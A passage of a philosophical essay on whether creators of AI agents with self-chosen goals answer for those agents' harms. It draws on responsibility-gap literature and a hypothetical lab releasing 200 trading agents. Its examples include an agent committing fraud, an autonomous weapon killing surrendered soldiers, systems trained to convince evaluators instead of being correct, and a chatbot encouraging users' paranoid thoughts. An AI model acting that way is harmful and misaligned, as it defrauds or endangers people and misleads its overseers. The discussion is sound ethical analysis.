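# Does Building an Agent with Its Own Goals Raise or Remove Its Creator's Accountability?

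## What a creator can be accountable for, and what counts as an independent goal

The accountability of creators for independent agents is a problem in moral philosophy, law and computer ethics. It arises when a person or organisation deliberately makes an agent that sets and pursues its own goals, and the agent then does harm. According to the removal claim, making an agent truly independent transfers responsibility for its acts from the creator to the agent. According to the increase claim, choosing to make an agent independent makes the creator more accountable. "Creator" here means whoever decides to make the agent and shapes it, not the user who later puts it to work. "Accountability" is used broadly here: people are accountable when others may rightly call on them to explain, accept blame, make amends or bear a penalty.

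Both claims appear in European Parliament documents dated within nine months of each other. A committee draft of May 2016 proposed that the more autonomous a robot is, the less responsibility other parties should bear, although it also proposed that a longer "education" should increase the responsibility of the robot's "teacher". The European Parliament (2017) then adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots, which stated that the greater a robot's autonomy, and the longer its training, "the greater the responsibility of its trainer should be". The resolution was not binding, and neither the draft's paragraph on this point nor the resolution's explains why autonomy should affect responsibility in the way it proposes.

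In *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They modelled the agent's behaviour as driven by a table. If the agent cannot modify the table, they argued, the designer bears full responsibility. If the agent can modify all of it, and can learn and form something like intentions, the designer still "retains strong moral responsibility". The drop from full to strong responsibility is hard to evaluate without knowing what the designer was originally responsible for, and in which sense.

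### The trading-agent case

Suppose a laboratory trains an agent to form its own long-term aims, makes 200 copies, and gives each one a trading account with real money in it. The laboratory can freeze an account, but it does not approve individual trades and cannot predict which aims a copy will settle on. Before release, it estimates that each copy has a 1% chance per year of committing serious fraud. It releases them anyway, and one copy commits serious fraud.

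The laboratory could easily have calculated the risk beforehand. With 200 copies, each with a 1% chance of committing fraud in the first year, it should expect two to do so. If the copies go wrong independently, the chance of at least one fraud is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Independence is a doubtful assumption for copies that share their training. In the extreme case where either all the copies commit fraud or none do, the chance of any fraud falls to 1%, but the expected number of copies committing fraud is still two.

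### Five kinds of responsibility

"The laboratory is responsible for the fraud" can mean at least five things:

- *Causal responsibility* is having been a cause of what happened. The laboratory's release of the copies is a cause of the fraud, and so is the power company's supply of electricity.
- *Answerability* is owing others an explanation. The people who lost money may demand to know why the laboratory let the copy trade.
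- *Blameworthiness* is deserving moral criticism. The laboratory deserves it if, say, it skipped a cheap safeguard to meet a launch date.
- *Liability* is a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty. A court may order the laboratory to refund the victims.
- *Forward-looking duty* is what someone has to do from now on because of the position they hold. The laboratory has 199 other copies to check.

Most lists of this sort derive from the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to AI and divides moral responsibility into authorship of an event and liability to blame for it. The paper uses "accountability" only for the second, a narrower sense than the one used here. Philosophers disagree about whether answerability is a separate kind of responsibility. Shoemaker (2011) argued that it is in *Attributability,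 Answerability, and Accountability*, and Smith (2012) replied with a unified account in a paper with the same main title. Their disagreement matters little to the laboratory's case, since asking for an explanation is different from asking for an apology even if a single relation underlies both.

A person can have one kind of responsibility without another. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes a scientist who is carrying a glass tube of toxins through a laboratory when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but nobody would normally condemn her. If she drops the tube on purpose, she also deserves blame. Whether or not a tube ever breaks, she has a duty to check her tubes for cracks.

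The same goes for the traders. If a hardware fault that no reasonable engineer could have foreseen corrupted the copy that committed the fraud, the laboratory bears little or no blame. Its causal role is unchanged, the victims can still ask for an account of what happened, and its duty to inspect the other 199 copies has become urgent. It may still be liable too, because under strict liability, as the European Parliament described it, the injured party need only prove the damage and a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. Conversely, if the victims miss the deadline for suing, the laboratory no longer has to pay but is just as blameworthy as before.

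So asking whether independence removes responsibility means asking several questions, and a yes to one settles little about the others. In a related point, Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both legal liability and moral authorship but sufficient for neither.

### Four things to answer for

It is also unclear what the laboratory is supposed to be responsible for. It could be the decision to build an agent that forms its own aims and give it access to money. It could be the design, which includes the training, the dispositions the training instilled, and the limits on each account. It could be the later supervision, such as whether anyone was watching the trades and how fast they could freeze an account. Or it could be the fraud the agent committed. A board might have had excellent reasons for building the agent but hired nobody to watch it, and careful design and supervision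 do not justify a project that was reckless from the start.

Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, traces many disputes about responsibility to a few common confusions between concepts. In this dispute, people often confuse the decision to create an agent with the agent's own act. The copy may well have chosen the fraud without the laboratory choosing it, but the laboratory alone chose to release the copy. Defenders of removal are therefore wrong to conclude from the copy's choice that the laboratory has nothing to answer for. Someone can also be gravely at fault for creating a danger without having done what it led to, so defenders of increase are wrong to infer from the deliberate release that the fraud was in effect the laboratory's own deed.

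Porter and colleagues guard against the slide by marking a machine's "decisions", "actions" and "omissions" with an asterisk to distinguish them from those of people and institutions. They list consequences separately, and they call any talk of transferring moral responsibility to an AI illegitimate. This last claim assumes that AI systems are non-voluntary actors, which cannot choose not to act as they do. Porter and colleagues assume this more than they argue for it, and anyone who thinks a sufficiently independent agent *can* choose will reject it. The asterisks are useful either way, because even if the trading copy were wholly to blame for the fraud, the decision to release it would still be the laboratory's.

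### Three grades of independence

People call very different machines autonomous. For the question of accountability, what matters is how far up the agent's choices go.

At the lowest grade of autonomy, the agent chooses the means to a goal that someone else has set. A trading agent told to maximise returns within the law, for example, decides which shares to buy. Engineers ordinarily use "autonomous" in this sense. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which picks its manoeuvres but has a fixed purpose of getting from one place to another safely and efficiently.

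At the middle grade, the agent also chooses intermediate goals. An agent told to fund a pension scheme might decide that it should first become an expert in timber. AI systems that do scientific research are roughly at this grade. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), they set their own subgoals within a task, such as inspecting a particular candidate next, but do not yet fully formulate the problems they work on. The system that comes closest to doing so picks its own research questions, but only within datasets that people supply.

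An agent at the highest grade forms or revises its final goals, which are the goals it pursues for their own sake. A trading copy that comes to want control of a shipping line, for reasons nobody gave it, would be at this grade. Totschnig calls this full autonomy and takes the idea from Kant, for whom autonomy meant giving oneself the law. Most writers on the long-term future of AI have thought it impossible for a rational machine, because changing a final goal is a bad way to achieve it. Totschnig replies that this argument rests on questionable assumptions about what goals are, and that an AI with a general understanding of the world and itself might well change its final goal as it develops. He claims only that such an agent is possible in principle, not that anyone can build one now.

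Here, "independent goals" means goals that the agent forms or revises itself. The trading copies have the highest grade by stipulation, but real systems are harder to grade. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) instructed a small language model to propose its own tasks whenever no user gave it one. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for finding perfect numbers and square numbers, all stock exercises in its training text. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger model and put thirteen copies of an agent on simulated islands for thirty hours each with no task. One copy built a monument, surrounded it with eight cubes and set itself the challenge of hopping all the way around without touching the ground. The researchers hadn't asked for this, but they had written a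 file that described the agent as curious and easily bored.

By one well-known definition, the hopping agent had a goal of its own. Luck and d'Inverno, in *Autonomy*, hold that an agent is autonomous if it generates goals from its motivations, and that a motivation is not itself a goal. Greed, for example, specifies no state of affairs to bring about, but it can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. By this definition, the robbery is the agent's own goal even if a designer wrote the greed. But if "satisfy your curiosity" counts as a final goal, then hopping was only an intermediate goal, and the researchers had set the final one. Nachkov and colleagues lean toward this second view, since they hold that an agent's immediate goals always stay within limits set by its implementation and instructions.

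It is also unclear whether current models have final goals in any demanding sense. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that the preferences expressed by a range of recent language models do not work as incentives on their behaviour. The paper did not test the most advanced models, and it leaves open whether language models have goals at all.

Having independent goals is different from being free of supervision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An agent that does sums unobserved in the background all month scores high on their scale but has no goals of its own, while a trading copy could choose its own final aims and still need permission for every order. Some definitions combine the two. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025),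 for example, defines a fully autonomous AI as one that can develop its own objectives *and* lacks responsible human oversight. For a creator, these are separate choices about design and supervision, and each may need its own defence. Autonomy is also a relation in Castelfranchi's (2011) account, so an agent may be autonomous from one party and not from another. The hopping agent, for instance, had no user directing it, but its makers had written its character.

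### Intended and unplanned independence

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can deliberately set an agent's level of autonomy, whatever its capabilities. Developers can decide how often the agent must consult someone, but they have less control over its goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways a model can acquire goals its developers did not want. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they meant. In one experiment, feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, but no better at being correct. Second, the model may draw the wrong general lesson from its training. An agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot still went to that spot when researchers moved the coin, and ignored the coin. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a publicly used version of ChatGPT that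 was rewarded in training for pleasing people and ended up encouraging some users' paranoid and suicidal thoughts, although no one had explicitly trained it to do so.

As stated, the claim that giving an agent its own goals increases its creator's accountability applies to creators who *chose* to make the agent independent. If the agent became independent without the creator planning it, the creator can be faulted only for poor design or poor supervision. The trading-agent case is mixed, because the laboratory intended the copies to form their own aims but didn't intend the aim that led to the fraud.

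### Control and knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions on blame. The control condition requires that the act was up to the person. The knowledge condition requires that they knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, what they were bringing about. Porter and colleagues include both in their test for moral authorship of an event. To blame someone, they also require that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care others could expect.

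Each condition has a looser and a stricter reading. Porter and colleagues take control to mean only that the person could have chosen not to start the thing. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, the philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow also require control over the course of events once it is under way. This stricter reading leads to the worry about a responsibility gap, where someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for doing so.

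Ignorance can cast doubt on whether someone is to blame for what they caused. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. But ignorance is not always an excuse. A driver who runs a red light and hits someone is not excused by never having heard of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it.

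The laboratory could have kept the copies switched off. Once they were trading, it could freeze an account but could not choose a copy's goals. It knew to expect about two frauds a year, but not which copies would commit them, when, or against whom.

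## Whether losing control and foresight excuses the creator

The best-known argument for excusing the laboratory comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which named the problem. Matthias starts with ordinary machines, where it is usually clear whom to blame. The operating manual describes how a machine will behave, which passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. People who burn down their houses with a candle are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because nobody expects candles to explode. Nobody is at fault if a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, so society bears the loss.

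Learning machines, he argues, upset this arrangement. In older software, a programmer wrote every instruction and could find and fix every error. The trainer of a neural network has only a matrix of weights that nobody can interpret directly, so the trainer has to test the network and see what it does. If the network keeps learning after release, the tests go out of date, and if it acts out of sight, its maker may hear of a fault too late to intervene. Some mistakes are unavoidable, since such a machine learns by trial and error. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

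1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The maker of a learning machine can neither control nor predict its particular actions.
3. So the maker is not responsible for those actions.
4. The operator is no better placed than the maker.
5. So no human being is responsible.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. Matthias thinks it unjust to blame the manufacturer, which could neither have predicted nor prevented that particular wait. He adds in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for *selling* such lifts if it failed to advertise the dangers properly, but calls this "a different point". For a creator, that point may be the more important one, because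 even if the whole argument is sound, it covers only what the machine did and leaves the decision to release it open to criticism.

### Sparrow's trilemma

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons, but relies less on unpredictability. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would have taken too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow then considers who could be put on trial for the bombing and rules out each candidate.

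The programmers of an autonomous weapon are to blame for what it does only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyers that it might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

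The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that the same would hold for autonomous weapons if autonomy were only a kind of unpredictability. But armies want smart weapons because they expect them to be more reliable than dumb ones, so he takes autonomy to mean instead that the officer's orders influence the weapon's choice of target without determining it. He thinks it unfair to blame the officer for a choice the machine really made. Nobody can punish the machine either, because it cannot suffer. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility in such cases.

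Sparrow's argument rests on a general form of the removal claim, that if an agent acts autonomously, from ends it has in some sense chosen, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. He concludes that deploying autonomous weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. A commander who deploys one anyway has done something wrong that was entirely within his control. Sparrow's argument could therefore help defend a creator against the charge of committing the atrocity, but it makes the charge of releasing the weapon more serious.

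Sparrow also compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but cannot fully answer for them. When child soldiers kill civilians, he says, nobody is responsible for the deaths. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* draws the opposite conclusion from the same case, arguing that most people would hold the officer who armed the child responsible, even though the officer could not control what the child did next. The second view seems more plausible, and if it is right, responsibility does not require control over the final act.

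### Predicting one fraud and foreseeing some fraud

Matthias's second premise is true of the trading-agent case, because the laboratory could not have predicted this fraud by this copy. But the knowledge condition concerns what someone could have foreseen, and that depends a great deal on how one describes the harm.

| What the laboratory might try to predict | Chance |
|---|---|
| A particular copy commits fraud on a particular day | about 1 in 36,500 |
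| A particular copy commits fraud within a year | 1% |
| At least one of the 200 copies does so within a year | 87% |
| At least one does so within two years | 98% |

The 87% figure assumes that the copies go wrong independently. On the same assumption, there is a 60% chance of two or more frauds in the first year. So the laboratory doesn't know which copy will cheat or how, but it can be fairly confident that at least one will.

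Matthias anticipated this reply and dismissed it in another footnote, writing that a statistical fact about how most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors and so cannot help decide who is responsible. It's hard to see why responsibility should need a guarantee. Someone who drops bricks from a motorway bridge all afternoon cannot predict which car they will hit, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

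The laboratory also had more control than the argument implies. Before any copy had formed an aim, the laboratory decided how many to release and how safe each had to be, though it could not choose what any copy would do. Each copy had a 1% annual risk of committing fraud, so releasing only five would have lowered the chance of a fraud in the first year to just under 5%. To get the same result with 200 copies, the laboratory would have had to cut each copy's annual risk to about 0.025%.

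This reply is weaker if all the copies share the same flaw, because the 87% then falls to 1%. The laboratory could truthfully say that it thought fraud unlikely, but it would have risked 200 frauds at once. The 1% is also an assumption. A real laboratory would have to estimate it by testing, and as Matthias points out, tests are less informative about a machine that keeps changing after release.

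*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* allows that there may be a gap in responsibility if the consequences were unforeseeable, but denies that this is the usual situation, since the kinds of accident a self-driving car can have are limited and well known. This argument is weaker for agents that choose their own final goals. The laboratory can list fraud, market manipulation and theft, but a copy might adopt a goal that leads to a harm nobody had thought of. The laboratory would know in advance that its list was incomplete, but it is unclear whether that is enough for blame, because "something else might go wrong" is true of almost everything people do. A gap seems most likely for kinds of harm that careful people would not have considered.

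### Tracing the harm back to the release

That answers the excuse about foresight, but Sparrow's worry was mainly about control. Lacking control at the crucial moment is not always an excuse, and the standard example is the drunk driver. By the time his car mounts the pavement, he may be unable to steer or even see the pedestrian. People still blame him, because he was sober when he started drinking and could have left his keys at home. Philosophers use the term *tracing* for holding someone responsible for what happened after he lost control because his earlier choice led to the loss. He must have had control over that choice and, when he made it, been able to foresee roughly the kind of harm that followed. If a stranger had secretly spiked the driver's drink, the crash could not be traced back to such a choice.

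*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. The driver did not know the seizure was coming but knew one was possible, and chose to drive anyway. The chapter concludes that the driver is responsible for the injury, even if a court decides not to punish. It applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon.

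By this test, the laboratory's position is poor. It was in full control when it released the copies, it had estimated the risk of fraud, and fraud followed. Skipping the estimate would not have excused it, just as not knowing the rule about red lights does not excuse a driver. The same chapter holds that people have a duty to consider what could go wrong with the things they use, and that AI developers should take even more care than other designers because they hand over decisions to systems whose choices they often cannot predict. Not knowing something that one should have found out is called *culpable ignorance*.

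The comparison with driving is imperfect, however, because the drunk driver hits the pedestrian himself, whereas the copy, not the laboratory, chose to commit the fraud after the release. If that choice was fully the copy's own, tracing may show only that the laboratory exposed people to fraud, not that it defrauded them.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), would deny even this limited connection. He argues that an autonomous robot's particular decisions are causally uncoupled from its origin, so it would make no difference whether a robot that started murdering people had been built by Boston Dynamics, the Taliban or Disney. This seems too strong, because if the builder made no difference, every builder's robots would commit murder at the same rate. Champagne accepts that training gives a robot tendencies, which "incline without necessitating" (a phrase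 he adapts from Leibniz). The 1% risk is one of these tendencies, and a different laboratory, or the same one with another year of work, might have produced copies with a 0.1% risk.

### When the loss of control was the aim

The laboratory wanted the copies to choose for themselves, so it intended to lose control over their goals, whereas drunk drivers don't usually drink in order to lose control of their cars. Champagne writes that when someone builds a robot to be intelligent, "its independent choices are not a bug but a feature".

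Champagne takes this to show how hard it is to blame the builder for what the robot does. He compares autonomous AI to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who decide for themselves where to fly, and asks whether it would be fair to blame a police officer for where such a bullet went. But he also asks whether anyone would issue such revolvers to the police. The obvious answer is no, and a police chief who did so would have to justify the decision. Champagne seems to agree, since he thinks society can refuse to let companies release autonomous robots, or can make the people who release them promise beforehand to answer for the results. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* argues more directly that if a responsibility gap ever appears, the cause will be people's decisions to deploy systems without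 knowing how they will behave, not the complexity of the technology.

Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, turns this into a rule for cases in which nobody seems responsible. Responsibility should go primarily to people who intentionally and voluntarily used their control in a way that made the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally from doing so. A laboratory that released the copies for profit meets both conditions. Gong thinks that, in theory, every case of a gap contains at least one such person. That is doubtful when the creator expects no personal benefit, as when a volunteer publishes an agent for others to study. It's also unclear why the volunteer should be held less responsible than the laboratory if both ran the same risk with strangers' money. Expecting to benefit seems more a reason to make someone pay compensation than to blame them.

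Grodzinsky and colleagues argued that a designer keeps strong moral responsibility for an agent free to rewrite itself. They were replying to Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had argued that computers are or may soon be moral agents. Grodzinsky and colleagues held that the designer stays responsible even if the agent meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. They also distinguished the user's view of an agent from the designer's. In the trading case, the victims see a trader that chose to cheat them, while the laboratory sees a system whose goals it decided to leave open.

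Because the laboratory meant to make the copies independent, it cannot say that it lost control by accident, or that it expected to be able to correct their goals later. This gives it more reason to be careful before release. But intending to make an agent independent does not mean intending it to commit fraud. Parents deliberately raise children to make their own choices, and nobody thinks they intend the bad ones. The laboratory's aim makes it fully responsible for the fact that the copies are out of its control. Whether it was wrong to give up that control is a separate question, on which the laboratory has a better argument than any so far.

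### The defence of justified risk

The laboratory can admit that it expected two frauds a year and argue that the risk was worth taking. People who run a vaccination programme may expect a few severe reactions among millions of doses, and nobody blames them for one if they run the programme well. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, adopts a standard account on which people deserve punishment for a harm if they intended it, or were recklessly indifferent or grossly negligent about it. Merely expecting the harm is not one of these conditions. The philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas, whom Champagne quotes, says that a soldier who shoots an arrow into a war zone and kills someone is not responsible for the death if she took all reasonable precautions.

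One of Matthias's own examples is a better case of justified risk than of lost foresight. A system detects lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its programmers have made it err on the side of reporting cancer, because missing a tumour is more dangerous than a false alarm. They know that it will wrongly alarm some healthy people. Matthias clears them because they did the best they could and the machine's limitations were known beforehand. He can hardly clear them on the ground that false alarms were unforeseeable.

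This seems right, so the 87% does not by itself show that the laboratory was to blame. But a creator who relies on this defence cannot also plead ignorance, since weighing a risk requires knowing about it. Suppose that a version with fixed, lawful goals would have had an annual risk of 0.1% per copy. Two hundred copies would commit an average of 0.2 frauds a year, so independence accounts for the other 1.8. The laboratory would have to show that the benefits of independent goals, not just those of automated trading in general, outweigh those 1.8 frauds. Matthias assumed in 2004 that simpler machines could not do the work, but his lifts and Mars vehicles needed only to learn, not to choose their own ends. Champagne thinks that smart machines without autonomy will meet most needs. The victims of the fraud may also never have heard of the laboratory, whereas people who accept a vaccine stand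 to gain from it.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, distinguishes two perspectives a designer might take on an agent's risks. From the low-level perspective, the designer frames each choice as an individual user would face it, while from the high-level perspective, the designer considers the combined effect of all the choices that agents of that type will make. People are often risk-averse about a single gamble, which Thoma thinks need not be irrational or immoral. Over a very large number of gambles, however, choosing the option with the best average outcome almost certainly turns out better, so she argues that from the high-level perspective agents should be risk-neutral in each choice.

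Thoma is more interested in how to design agents than in whom to blame, and she limits her argument to agents that act on behalf of humans. A copy that wants a shipping line for its own reasons hardly acts on behalf of the laboratory. But the laboratory itself made a single decision to release 200 copies, so the high-level perspective fits the release well. That perspective also distinguishes the creator from the users. If 200 customers had each switched on one copy, each would have run a 1% risk in the first year and could honestly say they did not expect a fraud, but the company that supplied all 200 could not. The users would also have little say over the design, and Thoma suggests that when designers try to serve users' values without giving them any control, most of the responsibility should probably stay with the designers.

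Considering the copies together makes it harder for the laboratory to plead ignorance, but it may also help the laboratory argue that the risk was justified. If the frauds are predictable across many copies, so are the profits and any wider benefits, and the case for release may be stronger for 200 copies than for one.

### What gap remains

If the laboratory's risk was justified and it took every reasonable precaution, then perhaps nobody deserves blame for the fraud, unless the copy itself does. In that case, something like Matthias's responsibility gap remains after all.

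Danaher argues that this leftover gap is mostly about punishment. Compensation is manageable, because the law can make someone pay without proof of fault, and insurance funds can cover the rest. Punishment is harder, because on a retributive view only people who deserve it should be punished. He argues that people tend to look for a culprit when they are harmed, that robots will cause more and more harm, and that neither the robots nor their makers will be suitable culprits. He calls the result a *retribution gap*. The claim about the makers is the weak point, because a reckless or grossly negligent laboratory would be a suitable culprit. However, Danaher thinks ordinary negligence is too slight a fault to justify retribution, so the gap could remain even where a laboratory was plainly careless and ought to pay compensation.

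Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the responsibility gap into four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (people's readiness to see to it that things go well). They reject the views that the problem is new and intractable, that it is imaginary, and that a new law or technical fix could solve it. They propose designing systems for "meaningful human control", which means aligning the whole arrangement of people and machines with the relevant human reasons and capacities. A creator who sets out to build an agent with its own goals seems to be deliberately giving up at least some of that alignment.

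Others doubt that there is any special problem. Daniel Tigard titled his paper *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, grants that gaps may arise but asks why anyone should worry about them. He argues that a manufacturer that was negligent, reckless or malicious is to blame, and that it's implausible that the system's autonomy would excuse it. If nobody acted in any of these ways, no wrongdoer is going free. Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is bad by definition. This reply doesn't achieve much, because Königs, as Champagne himself reports, would respond to such a definition by saying that there are no responsibility gaps, and the two would still disagree about whether autonomy excuses anyone.

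*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* takes a position close to Königs's. It argues that blame serves to prevent repetition and to affirm that the victim matters, and that both can be done in other ways. An engineer can repair the system, and a funeral can honour the dead without accusing anyone. The laboratory could likewise retrain the other 199 copies without deciding who was at fault. But that repair would come only after the first fraud. The prospect of blame gives a company a reason to spend money on safety beforehand, and Champagne is right that losing this incentive would be a real loss.

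Recent work on AI agents often conflates a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, where nobody is responsible, with the difficulty of finding the responsible people or getting them to act responsibly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates Matthias's argument on the ground that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack *complete* control over an agent's behaviour. But people seldom have complete control over the things others blame them for, so this premise is too weak to support the conclusion. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility in current agent systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable". The candidates include the agent's owner, the user who triggered the behaviour, the organisation that deployed it and the developers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer's command line. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that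 responsibility may become too diffuse to be effective. These last two papers mostly raise the second problem, which can arise even when somebody is responsible. For example, a person who drops chewing gum is responsible for it even if whoever steps in it never learns who dropped it.

### Answering without fault, and accepting blame by choice

A laboratory that was not at fault may still owe an answer to the people its agent harms. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, builds on Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but people would find him callous if he shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this by a principle he calls *strict moral answerability*, under which people must answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused it or helped to cause it and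 had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened, an acknowledgement of his part in it and an assurance that he took care.

Kiener applies this to engineers who tested a self-driving car rigorously and still contributed to a crash. It applies equally to the laboratory, which helped to cause the fraud and had a duty to guard against it, and so must answer for it however unpredictable the copy was. Many others may have to answer as well, which is why Kiener thinks AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. Shoemaker disagrees with the principle. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and he denies that the lorry driver is answerable for the death. The duty to answer is also fairly light. Kiener allows that "I did my best, but I failed" may be nearly all the driver has to say, although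 an inquiry that begins this way may turn up a fault that deserves blame.

If an explanation is not enough, someone could volunteer to take on more responsibility. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person accept blame in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. That person needs no other connection to the weapon's acts. Kiener has argued, following David Enoch, that suitably placed people can also do this afterwards, by declaring that they take responsibility. The usual objection is that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener now replies that the responsibility already existed, as strict answerability. So many people are answerable that it would be arbitrary to single one out, but a person who makes the declaration gives others permission to single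 them out.

At the laboratory, a named executive would sign for the copies before their release. The victims would know whom to call on, and the executive would have a personal reason to ask whether releasing 200 copies at 1% was a good idea. But a signature is a poor substitute for finding out what happened. If the laboratory was careful, the executive has promised to take blame that nobody deserves. If it was reckless, the people who made the reckless decisions are no less to blame because of the signature, and everyone might forget them more easily because an executive volunteered to take the blame.

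## Whether the created agent can answer for its own acts

If the laboratory took every reasonable precaution, only the copy that committed the fraud is left to blame. Defenders of the removal claim hold that responsibility passes to the copy even if the laboratory was careless. In both cases, blaming the copy makes sense only if it can be responsible for its acts, unlike the server it runs on. If it can't, the laboratory cannot pass its blame to the copy.

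Philosophers call a being that can do wrong and be blamed for it a *moral agent*. Most require more than the ability to act. Dogs can act, as Himma points out in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, but moral agents must also be accountable under moral standards. He describes two capacities that philosophers generally require. The first is free choice, which requires at least that the agent directly cause its own behaviour. Someone injected by an attacker with a drug that causes irresistible rage does not meet this condition. The second is knowing right from wrong. The agent must be able to use concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles such as the one against harming people without cause, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases.

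To be blameworthy for the fraud, the trading copy would have to know that cheating investors is wrong and recognise its own false statement as cheating. It would also have to be able to hold back for that reason, an ability philosophers call *responsiveness to moral reasons*. Some writers think it would also need feelings, or that other people would have to be able to punish it.

### Accountability without blame

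Floridi and Sanders, whom Grodzinsky and colleagues were answering, required much less of a moral agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argued that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Their argument depends on the *level of abstraction*, their term for the set of features an observer chooses to record. A mechanic and an insurer, for example, record different facts about the same car. At a given level, something is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes.

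One of their examples is Menace, a set of about 300 matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each box represents a position and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator chooses a move by drawing a bead at random, then removes beads after a defeat and adds more after a draw or a win. Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, so at that level Menace is not an agent. Over a tournament its play improves, so at that level it is one. But someone who can see inside the boxes finds only a fixed procedure for moving beads, and at that level Menace is again not an agent.

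Floridi and Sanders then ask the reader to imagine two carers in a hospital, one human and one artificial. Both adapt their treatment to what they have learned. One kills a patient and the other cures one. They argue that an observer who cannot tell which carer is the machine should count both as moral agents, because both can cause good or evil. They call an agent *accountable* for any good or evil of which it is the source, and *responsible* only if it also had the right intentional states. A rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, even though the dog treats the search as a game. If a machine is the source of something bad, people can repair, disconnect or delete it to prevent further harm, but this does not punish the machine.

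Being accountable in this sense means little more than having caused a harm and being a sensible thing to repair, which is much less than owing others an explanation or amends. The trading copy would be accountable for the fraud in this sense, and the laboratory would be just as blameworthy as before. Floridi and Sanders suggest dealing with the machine directly instead of looking for its creator, because large teams build software from other people's components and some programs are written by other programs. This makes the creator of some software hard to identify, but not when a laboratory decided on its own to release 200 copies.

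At a level of abstraction that includes only outward behaviour, an observer will find no difference between a human and a machine that behave alike. That may be enough for deciding what to switch off, but not for deciding whom to blame, because blame depends on what the agent understood and why it acted, which this level leaves out. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that it makes no sense to call something a moral agent without also treating it as responsible. This disagreement is partly about words. If "moral agent" means only a source of good or evil, Floridi and Sanders are right that machines can be moral agents, but that doesn't settle whether responsibility can move to them.

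### Machines as human products

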